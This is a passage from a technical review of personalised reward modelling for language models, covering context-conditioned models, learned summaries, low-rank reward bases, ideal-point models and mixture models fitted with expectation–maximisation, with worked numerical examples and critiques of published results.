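Because the group keeps changing, the transformer can't memorise one set of preferences. It has to learn how to infer preferences from examples, which is called meta-learning. For a new group, the developer only has to supply some examples.

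Zhao and colleagues tested this on 22 US demographic groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, training on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and testing on the rest. With 15 or 20 examples from a new group, the predicted answers matched the real distribution 7.1% better than the next-best method's on the US data and 8.4% better on the international data. A separate reward model trained on the same few examples did worse than the language model fine-tuned on them, probably because the reward model overfitted.

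These examples contain more information than their number suggests, because each y is the share of a group that chose an answer and so summarizes many people's responses. Zhao and colleagues also tested individuals, using 12 of a person's survey answers to predict another 18, and their method again did best. But all the questions were multiple-choice and in English, and the method is much weaker on real conversations. Ryan and colleagues' version correctly predicted 54–58% of choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, and 55–56% on PRISM, compared with 50% for guessing.

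### Written summaries

A record of past choices grows with every conversation, and much of it is about the topic rather than the person. A summary can leave out the topic, as long as the summariser selects the details that matter. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) train a summariser to do this, using a method called PLUS.

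The summariser is a language model that reads a user's past conversations and writes a short text z. The reward model then scores responses with r(x, y, z). Training alternates between the two. With the summariser fixed, the reward model learns from comparisons with the usual loss. With the reward model fixed, the summariser learns by reinforcement learning, and its payoff for a summary is

log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))

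The summary's reward is the reward model's loss with the sign reversed, so it is higher when the summary makes the user's actual choice more probable. Nobody has to specify what a good summary looks like, because summaries are judged by how well they help predict the next choice.

Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with several alternatives, all using a reward model with half a billion parameters. In Pets, half of the simulated users like to talk about cats and half about dogs. The PRISM test used five of a participant's conversations to predict choices in the sixth.

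| Condition | Pets | UltraFeedback, two users | UltraFeedback, four users | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Inferred vector | 100% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Past choices as text | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Summary, untrained summariser | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% | – |
| Summary, PLUS | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| True preference, stated in words | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% | – |

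With two UltraFeedback users, PLUS does as well as a model given the true preference, so the summaries must identify the right user. With four users, it closes only about half the gap between the pooled model and the model given the true preference. On PRISM, the only real human data in the table, it beats the pooled model by 3.1 points.

Training the summariser matters because a general-purpose summary can emphasise the wrong things. For one Pets user, the trained summariser wrote that the user wanted information about cats and not dogs, while an untrained one wrote that the user "prefers short, factual information". Using a larger model, GPT-4o, to write the summaries didn't solve this on the two-user data, where a three-billion-parameter reward model trained on them reached 59.3% accuracy, against 69.9% with PLUS. The difference was much smaller on the four-user data, 60.8% against 62.5%.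 Training only the summariser also did worse than PLUS, with accuracy between 42% and 54%.

PLUS can also use conversations in which the user never compared two responses. This matters because most chatbot users never label anything. Using such conversations lowered accuracy by only about one point with two UltraFeedback users.

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, works without training a reward model. A language model is given one of the user's past comparisons, with no other information about the user, and guesses which response they chose and why. The method discards the reasoning behind wrong guesses. It does this for ten random selections of past choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user, held back for this test. The language model uses those explanations to write a description of the user, or persona. The method then runs a similar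 search, with the persona in the prompt, to select the most informative past choices. The final prompt contains the persona and those choices.

Checking explanations against held-back choices is sensible, but there are few choices to check against. The median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' data made only seven choices. If three are held back, a set of explanations that predicts no better than a coin toss gets all three right one time in eight. Among ten such sets, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets all three right.

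The data came from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. Ryan and colleagues kept only prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation and pairs on which automated judges disagreed, and they reserved 89 of the Chatbot Arena users and 378 of the PRISM participants for testing. These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B:

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no user information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
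| With persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| With selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| With persona and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned on each dataset | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with personas | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The whole improvement here comes from the past choices, and adding the persona doesn't increase it. Personas helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B more. With personas alone, it went from 53.7% to 57.4% on Chatbot Arena.

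The pooled reward model is far more accurate than any of the judges, and adding personas to it changes its accuracy by less than the margin of error. The test favours the pooled model somewhat, because it trained on tens of thousands of comparisons from the same two sources, including pairs that the filters removed. But a developer with that much data would have the same advantage. An earlier gain over a generic judge may therefore reflect the judge's weakness more than the value of knowing the user.

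A person can also write the condition in dialogue with a language model. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 participants define "respectful" behaviour for a simulated farm worker and nine decide what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. GPT-3.5 suggested which features a participant seemed to be relying on and which others they might consider, and the participant replied. The model then judged new cases with the whole conversation as context, and was 9–12% more accurate than a version that collected feedback without the reflective dialogue. The study was small and didn't involve chatbot responses, but unlike the other methods, this one takes into account that people may not have settled preferences until someone asks.

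### Does the model use the condition?

A conditioned model may be accurate without using the condition. Swapping conditions between users can reveal this. In the 70/30 example, a model that correctly uses the group label predicts 87% of choices, but only 13% when everyone is given the wrong label. A model that ignores the label predicts 69% in both cases.

In a related check, Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether their personas matched what PRISM participants had said in advance they wanted from a language model. Personas written by the 70B model matched their own participant's statements 56.1% of the time and those of a randomly chosen participant 46–47% of the time. The personas do contain something personal, but much of their content would fit almost anyone.

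*Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), aims to measure personalisation more directly. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with the asker's earlier questions and a rubric listing the points that person wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Human raters gave the first kind 4.8–4.9 out of 5 for meeting the rubric and the second kind 1.4–1.5.

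Without any information about the user, the best reward model chose the right answer 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject area, so this figure measures how far personal wishes overlap with what people generally want. Ma and colleagues describe the right and rejected answers as similarly good, but raters scored the rejected ones 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, a difference that a pooled model could detect. When given the true rubric, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98–99% of the time, so models can apply a condition when it states exactly what the person wants.

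Inferring those wishes from the person's history is much harder. Adding the earlier questions to the prompt made existing reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict a rubric from the history. Using that rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often slightly exceeded the original score. As in the PLUS results, a reward model does better with a statement of what matters than with the raw history.

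They also fine-tuned five kinds of reward model with and without a user profile. With an 8B language model as the base, the profile helped in 12 of 15 cases, by up to 7.4 points. With a 3B base, results were mixed. In all three subject areas, a Bradley–Terry model on the 3B base without the profile scored higher (69–71%) than every model with a profile. The paper's appendix describes this model as still receiving some user context, so it isn't a perfectly clean pooled baseline. Still, the choice of base model and training method affected accuracy more than the profile did.

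### Readability, privacy and new users

| Condition | Can the user read it? | Personal data required | What a new user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | Yes | Traits such as age, sex or religion | A group's presumed preferences, immediately |
| Learned user vector | No | User ID and past choices | The generic vector |
| Past choices | Yes, but it may be long | The choices and the text they refer to | Personal scores after a few choices |
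| Written summary | Yes | Past conversations | Personal scores after a few conversations |

Stereotyping is the most obvious risk with demographic descriptions, since they apply a group's average to everyone in it. Learned vectors don't need demographic data, but the choices they are learned from may still reveal a person's religion or politics, and nobody can tell by looking at the numbers. A summariser could also infer someone's background from a conversation and write down a stereotype, though the user might notice it.

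Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training any of these models. They also suggest letting users edit or delete parts of their summaries, though they didn't test this. Editing a summary or deleting a user's vector would change what the reward model receives from then on, but it wouldn't remove the influence of that person's data on the shared parameters. Participants in the PRISM-X study viewed methods that ask for their preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics or chat history.

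A reward model that can accept a new user may still predict that user's choices poorly. In a version of Pets with users who preferred birds or rabbits, which were absent from training, PLUS reached 93.7%, compared with 72.5% for past choices as text and 44.8% for an inferred vector. An untrained summariser reached 85.8%, but with only three training runs, the difference from PLUS could be chance. Nam and colleagues report that all three approaches performed poorly on PRISM participants who weren't in the training data.

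## How do multi-head models and shared reward bases work?

A context-conditioned model receives the prompt along with information about whose preferences count, so the whole network has to learn how to use this information. Alternatively, a shared network can process the prompt and response without this information, and only the last step, which turns the network's output into a score, differs between people.

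### One head per annotator

The simplest version gives each person their own output layer, or head. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tried this in *Dealing with Disagreements* on 27,665 social media posts, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. BERT, an early language model, turned each post into 768 numbers, and each annotator's head used them to estimate the probability that the annotator would call the post hateful. Every post helped train the shared BERT network, but each head learned only from its own annotator's labels.

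They compared this with training 18 separate BERT models and with training one model on the majority label. The F1 scores below combine the share of flagged posts that were positive with the share of positive posts that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100.

| | F1 on individual labels | F1 on majority labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | – | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
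| 18 separate models | 60.9 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| One network, 18 heads | 63.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared network predicted individuals' labels better than separate models did, and it trained in about a seventh of the time. The combined vote of its 18 heads also predicted the majority label better than the model trained on that label.

A head can still have too little training data. In a second dataset, 82 annotators labelled the emotions in Reddit comments. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and six of them had fewer than 100. Few comments expressed any given emotion, so some heads had no positive examples. The multi-head model beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. With only the 53 annotators with the most labels, it beat it on four, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

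Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues doubted that the design would scale to datasets with thousands of annotators. They suggested grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group a head, an idea that *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) pursues. The model also has no head for a new user, which is a more basic problem for a chatbot.

### Heads for qualities

A developer can also train each head to score one quality of the response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy, and then take a weighted sum of the scores. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers extended this idea to personalisation by giving each user different weights.

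Suppose a long answer scores 2 for completeness and −1 for brevity, and a short one scores 0.5 and 1.5. A user with weights of 0.8 on completeness and 0.2 on brevity gives the long answer 1.4 and the short one 0.7, so the model predicts that they will pick the long one 67% of the time. Swapping the weights leaves the heads unchanged but gives the long answer −0.4 and the short one 1.3, so the prediction falls to 15%.

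Named qualities are easy to explain and adjust, but the developer has to choose them in advance, and people may disagree about other qualities instead. Somebody also has to supply the weights, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that users may struggle to say what weights they want. Their method, LoRe (low-rank reward modelling, unrelated to LoRA adapters), learns both the qualities and the weights from people's choices.

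### The low-rank form

The derivation starts from separate linear heads. A frozen reward model turns a prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y), which in LoRe has 4,096 numbers. User u's head is a vector θ_u of the same length, and the reward is their inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ θ_u

Put the heads of 1,000 users side by side, and they form a matrix Θ with 4,096 rows and 1,000 columns. If people's tastes had nothing in common, the developer would have to estimate every entry separately. The low-rank assumption is that each column is a combination of the same K columns, where K is small:

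Θ = V W, so θ_u = V w_u

V has 4,096 rows and K columns, and all users share it. W has K rows and a column w_u for each user. Substituting this into the first formula gives

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

The product e(x, y)ᵀ V is a list of K numbers, φ_1(x, y) to φ_K(x, y). These are the response's scores on K shared reward functions, which make up the reward basis. The vector w_u contains user u's weight on each one. By the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that the user prefers A to B is

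σ((e(x, A) − e(x, B))ᵀ V w_u)

Recommender systems use the same factorisation to fill in a table of users' film ratings from the few each person has given. A language model can produce too many responses to list in such a table, so LoRe calculates the basis scores from the embedding, which also lets it score responses that nobody has judged.

With eight basis functions, the saving is large:

| | Shared parameters | Parameters per user | Total for 1,000 users |
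|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear heads | 0 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 |
| Basis of eight functions | 32,768 | 8 | 40,768 |

The basis needs fewer parameters in total once there are nine users. More importantly, it leaves only eight numbers to estimate for each new user, and 19 comparisons are too few to determine 4,096.

P-RLHF's shared bank of user vectors is also a factorisation, but those vectors enter at the input and pass through the whole network. With a shared reward basis, the reward gap is linear in the user's weights w_u once V is fixed. Fitting a new user is then a logistic regression, which is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The low-rank form only helps if K, the number of basis functions, stays small. If K equals the number of users, each user can have their own basis function, and the model is equivalent to one with separate heads.

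### Learning the basis

Three teams proposed this form at about the same time. Their models are LoRe, PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues), and the reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closely related model of the same name.

| Method | What the developer trains | Each user's weights | How a new user gets weights |
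|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | A linear layer on frozen embeddings | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Fit to the user's choices |
| PReF | A network, starting from a factorised table of choices | Any sign, with a penalty on size | Logistic regression on questions selected for that user |
| Reward features | The whole network, with K outputs | Any sign | Logistic regression on the user's choices |
| PAL | A small network on embeddings, sometimes with the language model too | Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Fit to the user's choices |

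LoRe learns V and all the users' weights together by minimizing the usual loss. It averages the loss over each user's comparisons before summing across users, so someone with 200 comparisons counts no more than someone with five. Bose and colleagues tried between two and 50 basis functions and kept the number that did best on held-out data. They reported higher accuracy on three datasets than pooled training achieved, but Eldagla and colleagues later found that a formatting bug in the preprocessing code had affected those figures.

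Learning V and w_u together is hard because the model multiplies them, which creates many local solutions and makes the result depend on where training starts. PReF therefore begins by building a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It gets starting values from a singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and then refines them with the usual loss. Shenfeld and colleagues found that accuracy varied much more from run to run without these starting values.

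The table is only useful if many people have judged the same pairs, which PRISM participants rarely did. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants and add judgements until each prompt had 50, so their PRISM results are largely about simulated people.

PReF also selects what to ask a new user. Let d be the vector of differences between two responses' basis scores. The uncertainty about the user's choice between them is proportional to

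√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, p is the predicted chance of picking the first response, and β is a small constant. H grows in the directions that past questions have covered. Suppose the two basis functions are formality and length, and β is 1. The user has answered four questions with p near 0.5, each comparing responses that differ by 2 in formality and have the same length. H is then 5 for formality and 1 for length. A new pair that differs only by 1 in formality has an uncertainty of about 0.45, while one that differs only by 1 in length has an uncertainty of 1, so PReF chooses the pair that differs in length. It also generates the two responses so that they differ in the most uncertain direction. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

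The reward-feature model replaces a language model's final layer with K outputs and trains the entire network on comparisons labelled with rater IDs. Barreto and colleagues tested whether those IDs matter with simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They refitted the final layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new user from ten choices. The refitted model did no better than the original, while the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of choices. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture how people differ. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of rater IDs, because the refitted layer also had far more weights to estimate from the same ten choices. LoRe gives some reason to doubt the conclusion too, since it builds its basis on the frozen embeddings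 of a pooled reward model, though it uses user IDs to decide which combinations of them to keep.

All of these methods fit each new user's weights without using what they have learned about other users' weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a trained encoder to place the user in a space of preferences, with uncertainty that shrinks as the user makes more choices. Each basis function also has a position in that space, and the closer it is to the user, the larger the user's weight on it. Computing a new user's weights takes a single pass through the encoder, with no fitting for that user.

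The method also makes less confident predictions when the user's basis functions disagree. Suppose two equally weighted functions give reward gaps of +3 and −1. The average gap of 1 would normally mean a 73% chance of picking the first response, but the method lowers this to about 65%. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than LoRe, PReF and PAL on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM. A drawback is that the adjustment depends only on the weights and the gaps, so a user who cares equally about two things gets the same cautious prediction as one for whom the model has little data.

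### Distance from an ideal point

PAL starts from a different picture of preference, the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each user has a preferred point in some space, and the reward falls with distance from it:

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

Here f is a learned network that places responses in the space, and a_u is the user's ideal point. To share information between users, PAL builds every ideal point from K prototypes p_1 to p_K:

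a_u = w_u1 p_1 + … + w_uK p_K

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so each user lies somewhere between the prototypes.

Suppose f measures only length, in hundreds of words, and a user's ideal is 2. Answers of 100, 200 and 400 words then have rewards of −1, 0 and −4. The user picks 200 words over 100 about 73% of the time and over 400 about 98% of the time. A reward equal to a weight times length can't represent this user, because it always ranks either the longest or the shortest answer first.

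The difference from a reward basis is smaller than it seems. Expanding the square gives

−‖f(x, y)‖² + 2 f(x, y)ᵀ f(a_u) − ‖f(a_u)‖²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. If f is linear, the rest is a weighted sum of K basis functions, one for each prototype:

φ_k(x, y) = −‖f(x, y)‖² + 2 f(x, y)ᵀ f(p_k)

The ideal-point model is then a reward basis that includes squared features. The more general version of PAL, with a nonlinear f, doesn't reduce to this form. A second variant, PAL-B, replaces the distance with the inner product of the response's position and a preferred direction that depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their own form.

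PAL's best-known results come from the simulated TL;DR labelers that Li and colleagues used to test P-RLHF. For labelers in the training data, the larger PAL-B model predicted 92.8% of choices, compared with 91.1% for P-RLHF. For new labelers, PAL-B predicted 91.6% and P-RLHF about 55%. The second comparison overstates PAL's advantage because PAL received ten choices from each new labeler, whereas P-RLHF received none.

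Chen and colleagues also tested PAL-B on people's choices between AI-generated images. On test pairs that neither model had trained on, PAL-B was right 70.0% of the time and PickScore, a pooled model, 68.0%. PAL-B trained only 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen image model, while PickScore has nearly a billion. But PAL could beat PickScore even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same preferences, so personalisation can't explain that gain. When Chen and colleagues added colour filters to the images and created one group that liked red tones and another that liked blue, PAL-B's accuracy was 95.2% and a pooled model's was 75.4%.

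### Positive and negative weights

Whether weights can be negative determines which people a small basis can represent. In the 70/30 example, a single basis function might score A one point above B. A person in the larger group has a reward gap of 2.20 and so needs a weight of 2.20, while a person in the smaller group has a gap of −1.39 and needs a weight of −1.39.

If weights can't be negative, the best weight for the second person is 0, and the model predicts 50/50 even though that person picks B 80% of the time. LoRe also requires each person's weights to add up to 1. With one basis function, each person's only weight must be 1, so everyone gets the same reward and LoRe becomes a pooled model.

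A second basis function solves the problem. If the first gives A a lead of 2.20 and the second a lead of −1.39, then weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent both people exactly. In general, non-negative weights on K + 1 suitably placed functions can reach every direction that signed weights can reach with K.

Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this with 60 simulated users who often wanted opposite things. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, while a model with signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two basis functions, LoRe predicted 88.8%.

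When data are scarce, a few careless choices can make a signed weight negative and reverse a preference that the user shares with nearly everyone. PReF's penalty on large weights limits this, but it pulls the weights towards zero, where the model scores a relevant answer no higher than gibberish. A better starting point is the average of existing users' weights, which Chen and colleagues suggest for people who haven't made any choices yet.

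### Why the basis functions have no fixed meaning

It is tempting to read the basis functions as the things people care about, with one for formality, say, and another for length. With signed weights, the data don't determine the individual functions. For any invertible K × K matrix R,

(V R)(R⁻¹ w_u) = V w_u

Replacing V with V R and every user's w_u with R⁻¹ w_u therefore changes no prediction for anyone.

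Suppose φ_1 measures formality, φ_2 measures length, and a user's weights are 2 and 1. An equally good model could use φ_1 + φ_2 and φ_1 − φ_2, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5:

1.5(φ_1 + φ_2) + 0.5(φ_1 − φ_2) = 2φ_1 + φ_2

The first model seems to have learned formality and length, while the second has learned two mixtures that are hard to name. Yet the second model gives every response the same reward as the first. The data can determine only each user's overall reward function and the span of the basis, which is the set of reward functions that some choice of weights could produce.

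PReF's penalty on the size of the weights doesn't determine a unique basis, because rotating the basis leaves that size unchanged. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 rules out most changes of basis, but not all. If every user's weight on φ_1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on φ_2, the developer could replace both functions with more extreme versions and move users' weights closer to 0.5 without changing any score.

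Shenfeld and colleagues found recognisable themes in their basis. They had GPT-4 describe the responses that scored highest and lowest in each direction, and its descriptions suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had defined their preferences with similar labels. They also looked at principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Using these directions is a convention that picks out one version of the basis. The labels can still be useful, but they describe that version, and a slider for "basis function 3" would not reliably keep its meaning if the developer retrained the model.

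Heads for named qualities avoid the problem because ratings of each quality determine what its head measures. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can combine learned features with hand-designed ones for agreed standards such as safety or factual accuracy.

### Preferences outside the span

A user's reward must lie in the span of the basis, whatever their weights are. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a paper on teaching robots, makes the general point that choosing a finite set of features limits the rewards a system can learn.

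Suppose the basis covers only formality and length, and a new user cares whether an answer cites its sources. If two answers are equally formal and equally long, every set of weights gives them the same reward, so the model predicts 50/50 however many choices the user has made. If the answers with sources in the user's earlier comparisons were usually longer, the fitted weights will reward length, and the model will score a long answer without sources above a short one with them.

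Eight basis functions span a tiny part of the 4,096-dimensional space of possible linear heads, so a taste that pointed in a random direction would have, on average, 0.2% of its squared length inside the span. The design therefore depends on real tastes being concentrated in a few directions, and on the preferences in the training data revealing those directions. LoRe also can't use any property of a response that its frozen embedding doesn't capture.

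If the weights must also be non-negative and add up to 1, the model can represent only weighted averages of the existing functions. In the length example, PAL with prototypes at 100 and 400 words can represent someone who wants 250 words but not someone who wants 600. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive.

A larger basis can represent more people's preferences but requires estimating more weights for each person. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six basis functions when they had 40 judgements per new user on their augmented PRISM data. Barreto and colleagues needed at least 32 to maintain accuracy as their simulated users became more divided, even though those users differed on only 13 features.

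## Can a mixture discover groups that nobody has labelled?

A reward basis gives each person their own blend of shared reward functions. A mixture model makes a simpler assumption: the population consists of a few kinds of people, and everyone of the same kind has the same reward function. Nobody has to say in advance what the kinds are or who belongs to which. If there are K reward functions and a share w_k of people follow r_k, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A to B is

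P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

When the data record who made each choice, the likelihood of annotator i's choices is

L_i = Σ_k w_k Π_j σ(r_k(x_j, chosen_j) − r_k(x_j, rejected_j))

where j runs over that annotator's comparisons. The product holds each annotator to one reward function for all their choices, which is how the model can find groups without group labels.

### Expectation–maximisation

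Fitting a mixture seems circular. The developer needs to know who belongs to which group to fit the reward functions, but needs the reward functions to work out who belongs where. Expectation–maximisation (EM) starts with rough reward functions and alternates between two steps:

1. Calculate how probable each annotator's choices are under each reward function, multiply by w_k, and rescale the results to add up to 1. These are the annotator's membership probabilities.
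2. Refit each reward function to everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by their membership in it. Set w_k to the average membership.

Suppose three annotators each compare four pairs of answers, with one long and one short answer in each pair. Function 1 initially gives the long answer a 60% chance of being preferred, function 2 gives it 40%, and each function has a weight of 0.5.

| | Long answers picked | Probability under function 1 | Probability under function 2 | Membership in function 1 | Membership in the next round |
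|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 4 | 0.130 | 0.026 | 84% | 98% |
| Ben | 3 of 4 | 0.086 | 0.038 | 69% | 87% |
| Cem | 0 of 4 | 0.026 | 0.130 | 16% | 1% |

Refitting function 1 gives a new chance of picking the long answer:

(0.835 × 4 + 0.692 × 3 + 0.165 × 0) / (4 × 1.692) = 0.80

The same calculation for function 2 gives 0.30. The reward gap therefore changes from 0.41 to 1.39 for function 1 and from −0.41 to −0.83 for function 2, and their weights become 0.56 and 0.44. With these values, the next round separates Cem from the other two almost completely.

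A common shortcut, hard assignment, puts each annotator entirely in their most probable group. Function 2 would then learn only from Cem's four identical choices and would predict that people of this kind never pick a long answer. Either version can settle on a poor solution. For example, if both functions start out identical, they stay identical. The developer also has to choose K.

An alternative is to fit a reward model to each user and then cluster the models, but this works badly when each user has supplied little data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that fitting groups and reward models together sorted users more accurately. Joint fitting also outperformed clustering methods that were given the true features behind the users' preferences.

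### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied EM with hard assignment to reward models for language models. They first argued that one reward function isn't enough. Suppose the reward is a linear function of a response's features, φ* contains the pooled model's parameters, and φ_u contains the right parameters for group u. They proved that

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / (4D)

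where η_u is the group's share of the data and D is the maximum length of the feature vector. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. In the 70/30 example, ε is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so ε(1 − η_u) is 0.49 for the smaller group and 0.21 for the larger one. These are exactly the distances from the pooled probability of 0.69 to the groups' own probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9.

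A second theorem gives a lower bound on how much reward a group loses when the policy is trained on the pooled model. It shows only that one reward function can't match groups that disagree, though Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result.

Even with a correct reward function for each group, a single policy still has to serve everyone. They trained it for the worst-off group. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it. This requires comparing rewards between groups, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't put them on a common scale. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off.

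The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews but ignored length, while the max–min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. However, these preferences are compatible, so one review can satisfy both groups.

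The second experiment used Tulu2-7B and opposed preferences from the P-SOUPS data. Each of its three tests mixed two groups of 30 training users. EM had sorted all the users correctly by the fourth round. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained pooled reward models on different ratios of the two groups' data. The accuracies below come from one of the tests, and the win rates against the original Tulu2-7B are averages over all three.

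| Training data | Reward model accuracy, larger group | Reward model accuracy, smaller group | Policy win rate, larger group | Policy win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max–min | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

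The pooled models clearly fail the smaller group, but the evidence for the max–min policy is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the clustering only for groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the gains are 1.4 and 4.3 points. Each test used 50 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, and even the three-test averages have a margin of error of about 8 points. The experiment also doesn't show whether EM would find a group outnumbered ten to one, or one whose members are less consistent than simulated users.

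### What anonymous choices leave open

EM could separate Ana from Cem because each made several choices. Suppose instead that each person in the 70/30 population makes one anonymous choice between A and B. The likelihood then depends only on the average prediction, so any two functions that average 69% fit perfectly. If EM starts from 60% and 40% as before, it reaches 77% and 60% after one round, with weights of 0.54 and 0.46, and then stops. Both functions favour A, although 30% of the population usually picks B.

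Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what such data leave open. They score a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and assume that people without a preference pick at random when they have to choose. Three quantities describe a population's response to a pair:

- μ, the average score
- τ, the variance between people's own average scores, which measures lasting disagreement
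- α, the share of responses that express no preference

Anonymous choices determine only μ, which is 0.38 when 69% of choices are for A. Any τ and α fit equally well as long as α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². Besides the 70/30 population and the one in which everyone is equally inconsistent, a population with many indifferent people can therefore produce the same 69/31 split:

| Population | τ | α | Chance that a person repeats their choice |
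|---|---|---|---|
| 70% pick A with probability 0.9, 30% with probability 0.2 | 0.41 | 0 | 78% |
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
| 38% always pick A, 62% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.62 | 69% |

In the last population, nobody prefers B at all.

Repeated choices by the same person reveal τ, because two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, and the difference is exactly τ/2. In the 70/30 population these rates are 43% and 22%. Repeats don't reveal α, but letting people say they have no preference does. Saravanan and colleagues conclude that a developer can't tell from anonymous choices between two responses whether to personalise, average out noise or ask more questions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relays a similar argument from Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend collecting richer feedback.

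Comparing more responses to the same prompt can also help, because in the Bradley–Terry model a group's reward gaps for some pairs determine its gaps for the others. With n responses and two groups, there are n(n − 1)/2 observable choice probabilities, each giving one equation. There are 2n − 1 unknowns, made up of n − 1 reward gaps for each group and the groups' relative size. Four responses give six equations for seven unknowns, while five give ten equations for nine.

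Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models is generically identifiable when there are at least five items. This means that only one pair of groups fits the choice probabilities, except in a set of cases with zero volume. The result doesn't require annotator IDs, but it assumes exactly two groups and exact choice probabilities, which would require unlimited data.

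Choices among three items provide more information than choices between two. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) shows that, when the groups' relative size is known, three items are usually enough to identify the groups if people choose from all three as well as from pairs. But *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) constructs two different mixtures that neither pairwise nor three-way comparisons can tell apart. Its algorithm uses several comparisons from the same kind of person at a time and recovers the groups if they differ enough.

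Reward models score texts that nobody has compared before, so results for a fixed list of items apply to them only loosely. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) is more relevant because it gives a generic identifiability result for mixtures of models that score items by their features. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, still describe such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

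### MiCRo

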